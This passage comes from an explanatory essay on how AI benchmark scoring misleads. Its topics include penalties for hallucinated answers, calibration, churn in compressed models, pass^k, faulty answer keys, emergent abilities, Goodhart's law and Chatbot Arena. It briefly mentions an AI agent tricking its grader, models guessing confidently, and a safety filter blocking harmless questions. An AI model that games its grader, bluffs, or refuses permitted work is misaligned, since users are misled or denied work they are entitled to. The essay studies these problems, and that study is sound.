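The guesser now gets $70 - 30/3 = 60$, the same as the abstainer. A blind guess gains nothing on average, but a test-taker who can rule out two of the four options gains an average of a third of a mark by guessing between the other two. That seems fair, since ruling options out takes some knowledge. The American SAT once penalised wrong answers and told test-takers so in its instructions.

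This correction makes blind guessing pointless, but a false answer may do more harm than that. If a wrong answer costs $L$ marks and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - L(1-p)$ from answering. That is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the evaluator therefore sets

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2.) At $t = 0.75$ the guesser scores $70 - 3 \times 30 = -20$ and the abstainer still scores 60.

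*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, reports a similar result for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a mark, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the prompt told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

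### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the penalty doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Evaluators can reward honest confidence with a proper scoring rule, one under which a test-taker gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. The best known is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

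$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Overstating and understating confidence both cost something.

A model can have a low calibration error and still give users false answers. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get every answer wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero.

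### Benchmarks that count abstentions

SimpleQA (2024) sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and its creators suggested a penalty for wrong answers, but developers often quoted only the accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes such a penalty in its headline score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its prompt tells the model that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as 0.

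The index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the two published figures. The table shows some leading models since the launch in November 2025, using Artificial Analysis's launch results and later leaderboards. The last column is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

| Model | Period | Right | Wrong | Index | Wrong when not right |
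|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Late 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Late 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

The penalty reverses the order in both of the first two periods. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra one point ahead on the index, too small a lead to mean much. On the latest leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures. It seems to have a small share of wrong answers mostly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time, about as often as Claude 4.1 Opus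 did a year earlier.

A penalty of 1 implies a threshold of 50%, which is an arbitrary choice. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, so it should carry a larger penalty. For the two models from spring 2026, though, the choice of penalty hardly affects which one ranks higher, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about 0.13 of a mark, equivalent to a threshold of 12%. This assumes that neither model would have answered differently if the prompt had stated another penalty.

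Evaluators can also avoid picking one threshold by averaging over many. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like these. For example, an evaluator could give 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive as the penalty, and average the result over every $t$ from 0 to 1. A model that answers exactly when its confidence $q$ is above $t$ then scores $(1+y)/2 - (q-y)^2/2$, where $y$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term depends only on whether the answer is right, and the second is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, halved and with its sign reversed.

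Over-abstaining is a more serious problem. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored 0 on AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. It would rank far lower now. The rate in the table's last column is much easier to game. In autumn 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the rest. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers together would expose this, and a second run in which the model has to guess would show how many questions it can answer correctly.

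### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule because specialised hallucination tests have little influence. If the penalty is unstated, a model that rarely answers can be best under one penalty and a model that often answers can be best under another, whereas a single model that is told the penalty can be best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. They accept the drawback that real users seldom say how confident a model should be before it answers.

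They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

Small models may not follow the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have risen or stayed level. The models responded to the wording rather than the threshold, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model abstains based on how likely its answer is to be right. These results may not apply to frontier models, which did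 respond to the threshold.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the incentive into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount the researchers could adjust. The table shows Qwen-3-4B before training and after training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining. At that reward, answering is worthwhile only above 65% confidence. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3.

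| Qwen-3-4B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 35.0 | −30.0 |
| Untrained, may abstain | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 38.1 | −16.5 |
| Trained, may abstain | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 37.7 | 17.1 |

Training cut wrong answers by more than half but also lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with the untrained model that could abstain. Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a false answer. There is no gain at a penalty of 1 and a large gain at 3. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.) The same reward made the smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. On open-ended mathematics, though, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there was hardly anything to reinforce.

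Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reached a better trade-off. Their reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the whole response and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. Since "I don't know" contradicts nothing, it gets the same reward as a right answer. A second term in the training objective penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which discourages it from abstaining on everything. On short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and its accuracy held up when the prompt asked for a best guess. So did its scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions, although the researchers had arranged to stop training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, which ruled out larger drops in advance.

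Learned abstention can be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions when the threshold was more lenient. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% or less.

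### How much of the problem is marking?

Some false answers arise before anyone optimises a benchmark score. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this alone produces errors even if the text contains none. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that marking is why such errors survive later training, but their proof about abstaining shows only what a score-maximising model would do. Neither of their papers compares models developed under different marking rules, which would test the explanation directly.

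Models also seem to have information about their own limits that they don't use. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest tendency to answer with the strongest tendency to abstain in ten open models, just before they began to reply. The gap distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the relevant internal components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often. A habit of guessing learned from right-or-wrong rewards would produce this pattern, but other features of training might too.

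There is a stronger case that marking affects which remedies developers adopt. Kalai and colleagues had each of their four frontier models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced false answers in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who added it would therefore publish a lower accuracy for a more reliable model. When each wrong answer lost one mark, the same safeguard raised Gemini's score from 43 to 52 and Grok's from 2 to 21.

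## What an average score leaves out

Evaluators usually average a model's marks into one score, and very different sets of marks can have the same average. Two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right may succeed on the same 70, or have as few as 40 correct answers in common.

### Changes that cancel

Developers often compress a finished model so it runs on cheaper hardware. A common method, quantization, stores the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. If the compressed model scores about the same as the original on a few benchmarks, developers usually conclude that it lost very little.

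In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared quantized models with the originals item by item. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. But under five of the six schemes, a large share of answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They call these changes flips, and the share of items that flip is the churn.

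The flips balance because a model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. Otherwise, a damaged model should lose more right answers than it gains, because a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. When the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered an MMLU question correctly, the average gap in probability between its top option and the runner-up was 0.76. When it was wrong, the gap was only 0.43, so a small disturbance was more likely to change the answer. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

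Suppose the original model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. Three of those answers would become wrong. About 5.3 of the 40 wrong answers would also change, and if a third of those became correct, the model would gain 1.8 correct answers. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is usually higher than a third, since the remaining options aren't equally likely. If it were half, the gain would be 2.6, and the score would fall by only 0.4 points even though more than 5% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

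Flips can matter even when the compressed model is right as often as the original. Dutta and colleagues' best evidence for this comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which the model writes its replies freely. Compressed models with many flips did significantly worse there than their originals, as judged by GPT-4 and by the researchers' own reading. Eighty conversations is a small sample, but the flips did indicate damage that accuracy had missed. Flips also matter to a company that has tested the original model on its own cases, because some of the cases that passed may now fail. They may not matter to someone whose task closely resembles the benchmark, as Dutta and colleagues concede, and many of them must come from questions on which the model was close to guessing.

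*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines the same pattern in public item-level results for 1,707 pairs, each a compressed model and its original on one benchmark or part of one. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, and the median churn was 12%. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

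Most of these pairs involve models from 2023 that volunteers compressed. In a newer group released by one vendor, median churn was 4.8%, compared with 13.7% in the older group. But the changes in accuracy were smaller by the same factor, so churn was still about five times as large as the change in accuracy.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

Differences in which questions are answered correctly can cancel even more completely between two compressed versions of one model. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. He repeated this with five different samples of the text that each method uses to tune the compression. On average, the GPTQ version scored 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%. The GPTQ version alone was right on 9.12% of the items, and the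 AWQ version alone on 8.54%. Those figures differ by 0.58 points, the gap that a report would normally show, but they add up to a churn of 17.66%, the share of items that only one version got right.

This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons, but churn was typically about 13 times the accuracy gap. In five of the eight, changing only the tuning sample reversed which method did better.

A developer can't use an ordinary significance test to establish that the two versions are equally accurate, because the test may miss a difference when there are too few questions. A paired equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is negligible. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 2 points. The test then compares the versions question by question and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference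 lies between −2 and +2 points.

For each item, let the difference be 1 if only one chosen model is right, −1 if only the other is, and 0 if their results match. If the two models are equally accurate overall, the average difference is 0 and its variance on a single item is simply the churn, $c$. With $n$ items, the standard error is therefore

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}.$$

With a churn of 0.1766 and 1,000 items, that is 1.33 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 times as far, or 2.2 points, to each side. It is already wider than the margin, so a single comparison of this kind couldn't pass even if the two versions had tied exactly. To find how many items would be enough, Singh uses

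$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, c}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the margin. With $m = 0.02$ this gives 2,730.

Even that number of items is somewhat too low. If the models are truly equal, using 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of ruling out a difference above +2 and an 80% chance of ruling out one below −2. The test has to rule out both, which would happen only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the number of items to about 3,780.

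The number of items needed depends on churn, not on how hard the questions are. By Singh's formula, at the churn typical of a compressed model and its original, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 items on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, which is far harder. GPQA contains fewer than 749 items. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed. Passing the test would show only that the two models are about equally accurate, since they could still disagree on many items.

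He also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin declared in advance or item-level results for the benchmarks in question. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, 10 were based on enough items for a 2-point margin by his formula. The missing item-level results are the bigger problem, because without them nobody outside the organisations concerned can run the test.

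Any such comparison assumes that the evaluator marks both models in the same way. Singh found that the standard GSM8K setup comes with two rules for extracting the final answer from a response. Switching from the strict rule to a more flexible one raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same responses. The strict rule had discarded 617 of 1,000 responses, many of them because the model put a dollar sign in front of the number. At least 336 of those 617 had the correct answer.

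Ignoring the required format is a fault if another program has to read the answer, but it has nothing to do with mathematics. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and stronger models probably follow formats better. Still, the effect was larger than that of any compression method in the study. Anyone who compared two models marked under different rules would have mistaken the effect of the rules for a difference between the models.

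### Right once and right every time

Average accuracy also doesn't distinguish a model that always fails certain questions from one that sometimes fails any question. Suppose one model always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right and fails the other 10, while a second has a 0.9 chance of getting each question right, independently on each attempt. Both average 90%. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly eight times in a row, the first model still scores 90%, but the second averages $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

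Evaluators can tell them apart by repeating each question. If a model is right on $r$ of $n$ tries, the estimated chance that $k$ tries would all succeed, written pass^k, is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that answers a question correctly on five of six tries has an average score of 83% on that question. If four of those six tries are picked at random, the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The better-known pass@k instead measures the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is correct.

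In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. When a model had to be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each variant, the same five averaged 86%.

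| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The first three figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are almost the same, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. It fails some families because they contain one variant that it reliably gets wrong, and asking again wouldn't help. GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, is erratic. Its rate of succeeding at least once is almost 25 points higher than its rate of succeeding every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never got right in six tries, and half from questions on which its results varied.

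The 16-try score also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. Refusals account for some of the gap, since the provider's safety filter blocked 1.6% of Claude's responses to these harmless questions. Counting Claude's non-answers as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models evaluated came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. On the 136 original questions, one from each family, individual people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. The researchers did not ask people to answer every variant four times, so the results do not show that people are more consistent than models.

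Someone who can recognise a bad answer and ask again will care more about pass@k. For an automated process that nobody checks, the relevant measure is closer to pass^k. Mean single-try accuracy lies between the two but doesn't determine either.

### Groups within the average

An unchanged average can also hide a decline on a small group of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 950 in English and 50 in Welsh, and the old model gets 80% right in each language. If its replacement gets 82% in English and 42% in Welsh, the overall score is still 80%.

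| | English (950) | Welsh (50) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 760 right | 40 right | 800 right |
| New model | 779 right | 21 right | 800 right |

Both models score exactly 80%, but Welsh speakers would find the new one nearly useless. A larger sample with the same mix of languages would not show this in the overall score.

Compressing a model or otherwise reducing its size can lower its accuracy disproportionately on certain subgroups, according to work by Hooker and colleagues cited in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025). In their own experiments, Rai, Kothari and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama 2 to recognise paraphrases, and the two smaller versions reached 89.1% and 89.0% accuracy. Across the family, though, models of different sizes generally relied on different words in the input, and their stated confidence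 corresponded to different rates of being right. The methods for estimating which words a model relies on are approximate, so the finding about confidence is firmer. It means that a hospital that acts only on a model's most confident predictions could get worse results from a replacement with the same accuracy.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen was right on all 16 tries in 68.9% of families, but its score was 45.5 points lower on families with images than on those with text alone. The difference was 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who needs a model to read charts would learn more from the image score than from the total.

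The obvious remedy is to publish a score for each group, but small groups give noisy scores. With 50 questions and an accuracy around 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points. The collapse in the Welsh example would stand out clearly, whereas a fall of 10 points might be chance. A benchmark meant to protect a minority of users therefore needs many more items about them than their share of the population would suggest. (Averaging across whole benchmarks hides declines in the same way.)

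### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key also distort scores. If 10% of a benchmark's listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time will score about 85.5%, and one that is right 99% of the time will score about 89.1%, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to about 3.6. Progress would seem to stall just below 90%, and the benchmark would look saturated, even though the ceiling came from errors in the key. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because the model would have to give the same wrong answers as the key, which it may have seen in training.

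MMLU was an early case of a benchmark with faulty questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers checked a subset of the questions by hand, tracing them to their original sources where they could, and found too many errors to ignore. They released the checked questions as MMLU-Redux. They also found the errors difficult to correct automatically, even after labelling them by type.

Harder benchmarks are more vulnerable to errors because fewer people can check the answers. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42%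 of the original 350. A model could still match the answer key on a badly worded problem, so the highest possible score on the original version was not necessarily 58%.

Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports that, according to Epoch AI, all models scored higher on the new version while their ranking stayed similar. So the errors had mostly made models look worse than they were, and had affected comparisons between models less than the scores themselves. This agrees with the ImageNet result described earlier.

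But errors don't always affect every model equally. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems from FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem had a faulty grader, and only five entries turned out to have solved it, all versions of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 Pro. The other problem was misstated. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. The tier has about 50 problems, each worth about 2 percentage points, so faults in problems that only the strongest models can solve lower those models' scores.

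Easy questions need checking too. Kelly and colleagues began their audit with 251 families of simple questions and discarded 115 because of ambiguity, wrong answers, problems with grading, or variants that changed the task. Faulty tests similarly undermine coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

### When every step has to be right

The last distortion comes from all-or-nothing marking of long answers. If a task has ten steps and earns a mark only when all ten are right, a model with an independent 0.80 chance of getting each step right scores $0.80^{10}$, or 11%. At 0.95 per step, it scores 60%. The model has improved moderately at each step, but the jump in score makes it look as though it has acquired a new ability.

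This arithmetic is central to a dispute about how abilities appear as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size and then rises well above it, which nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If abilities arrive like this, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

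In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and an answer has $L$ tokens, the chance of an exact match is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

If the answers in that example were five tokens long, the three scores would correspond to per-token accuracies of about 40%, 60% and 96%. That is a fairly steady increase, given that the last model is more than 13 times the size of the one before it.

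"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, the small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be slightly better than chance. On a 50-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 1% would get nothing right about 60% of the time.

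A survey of published claims supported the same conclusion. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a metric that gave a mark only if the right option was the most probable. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family of models with the Brier score, the apparent jumps in performance disappeared.

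*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that part of the survey used a formula that can miss jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues set, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. This doesn't affect the 92% figure, because it comes from abilities that other researchers had identified by hand.

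Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of several sizes and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On eight of 12 benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability that a model gave to the right option followed the same pattern, so right-or-wrong scoring can't fully explain this pattern.

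The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this needn't mean the models were getting better at the task. For example, a model that is completely certain of a random letter on every four-option question has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that gives each letter 25% has a better score, 0.75. Neither model knows anything about the questions, so a smooth improvement in the score can be as misleading as a sudden one.

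Du and colleagues found that performance rose gradually once it had started to rise. This supports the claim that some abilities are hard to predict from weaker models, but not that they arrive all at once. Evidence of real jumps comes mostly from small models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition fell into two distinct groups, successes and failures, even under a continuous measure of error, though that measure is still demanding because it uses the worst token in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also finds abrupt changes with continuous measures taken inside the model.

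Scoring by exact match probably explains many of the famous jumps, but not every threshold. It is still reasonable when the user needs all ten steps to be right, because for that user the rise from 11% to 60% is real. Using the same score to forecast is a mistake. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the ten-step task only 0.6% of the time, which on a small test looks the same as having no ability at all. An evaluator who wants early warning also has to measure accuracy on the individual steps.

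## Selecting the best score to publish

All the distortions described so far could occur even if a developer tested one model once and published the result. Developers usually test many versions of a model, often with several prompts and sets of tools, and then choose which scores to release. Even if each test is fair, the highest score will tend to overstate what the model can do, because a version can score highest through luck as well as ability.

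### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy. In 1975 he observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. People now apply the idea to all kinds of measures. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is more about corruption. The more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will try to manipulate it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

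*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can weaken its link to the goal. The simplest is regressional Goodhart: any imperfect measure contains some noise, so picking the highest value also selects for favourable noise. The model at the top of a leaderboard is therefore probably good, but chance has probably also raised its score.

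In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Errors in a benchmark's answer key cause this, because a model near the top of the scale can raise its score only by matching the wrong answers.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. This problem affects leaderboards based on people's votes, and LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length, headers, bold text and lists.

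Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a story, perhaps a legend, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An evaluator wants to find the best model, but a developer wants its own model to look best. The developer can train on the test questions or submit many versions and keep the highest score. An AI agent can similarly raise its score by tricking its grader.

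### How far to discount a high score

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Write a model's score as $M = A + \varepsilon$, where $A$ is its ability and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent of ability and averages zero. Suppose both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and let $\mu$ be the average ability of the models in the comparison. The share of the variance in scores that comes from ability is

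$$r = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now consider $D = (A - \mu) - r(M - \mu)$. Its covariance with the score is $\sigma_A^2 - r(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2) = 0$. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so the score carries no information about $D$, and the average of $D$ is zero whatever the score. It follows that

$$E[A \mid M = u] = \mu + r(u - \mu).$$

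When a group of models averages 70% on a 198-question benchmark, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, $r$ is 0.70, and a model that scores 80% has an expected ability of 77%. If the models are instead near-identical versions of one model, and their abilities have a standard deviation of only about 1 point, $r$ falls below 0.09. A version that scores 80% then has an expected ability of about 71%, so almost all of its lead over the average is luck.

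With normal noise, $r$ is always positive, so a higher score is still a reason to expect a better model. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the relationship can reverse among the very highest scores if the noise produces extreme values often enough (technically, if it has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal). Benchmarks might come close to this if most scores were off by a point or two and a few were off by thirty because a model had seen the answers.

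The calculation so far starts from one observed score. A developer who tests $N$ equally good versions and publishes the highest score gains, on average, $c_N$ standard deviations of noise, where

$$c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx.$$

$\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance of a value below $x$. The formula weights each value by the chance that one version scores that value and the other $N-1$ score below it. The gain is 0.56 standard deviations for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the advantage comes from the first few versions.

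If 27 versions of a model each had a true accuracy of 80% on GPQA Diamond, with a noise of 2.8 points, the best score would average nearly 86%. This estimate is a little too high because the versions all answer the same questions and so share some of the noise. If the noise in any two versions' scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from nearly 6 points to about 4.

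### The Leaderboard Illusion

Twenty-seven is the number of unreleased models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

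$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

LMArena's operators choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. They publish these strengths as ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the operators fix the scale by assigning one model an arbitrary rating.

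In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. They found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard, and none from academic labs on any leaderboard. A provider could see how its variants performed and publish only one rating. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

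To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each, but a provider that can pick the better result benefits from this kind of error. The 38-point gap between the different versions probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

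Private testing also gives providers more data. Providers that run their own models see every prompt that Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. When Singh and colleagues increased their own variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

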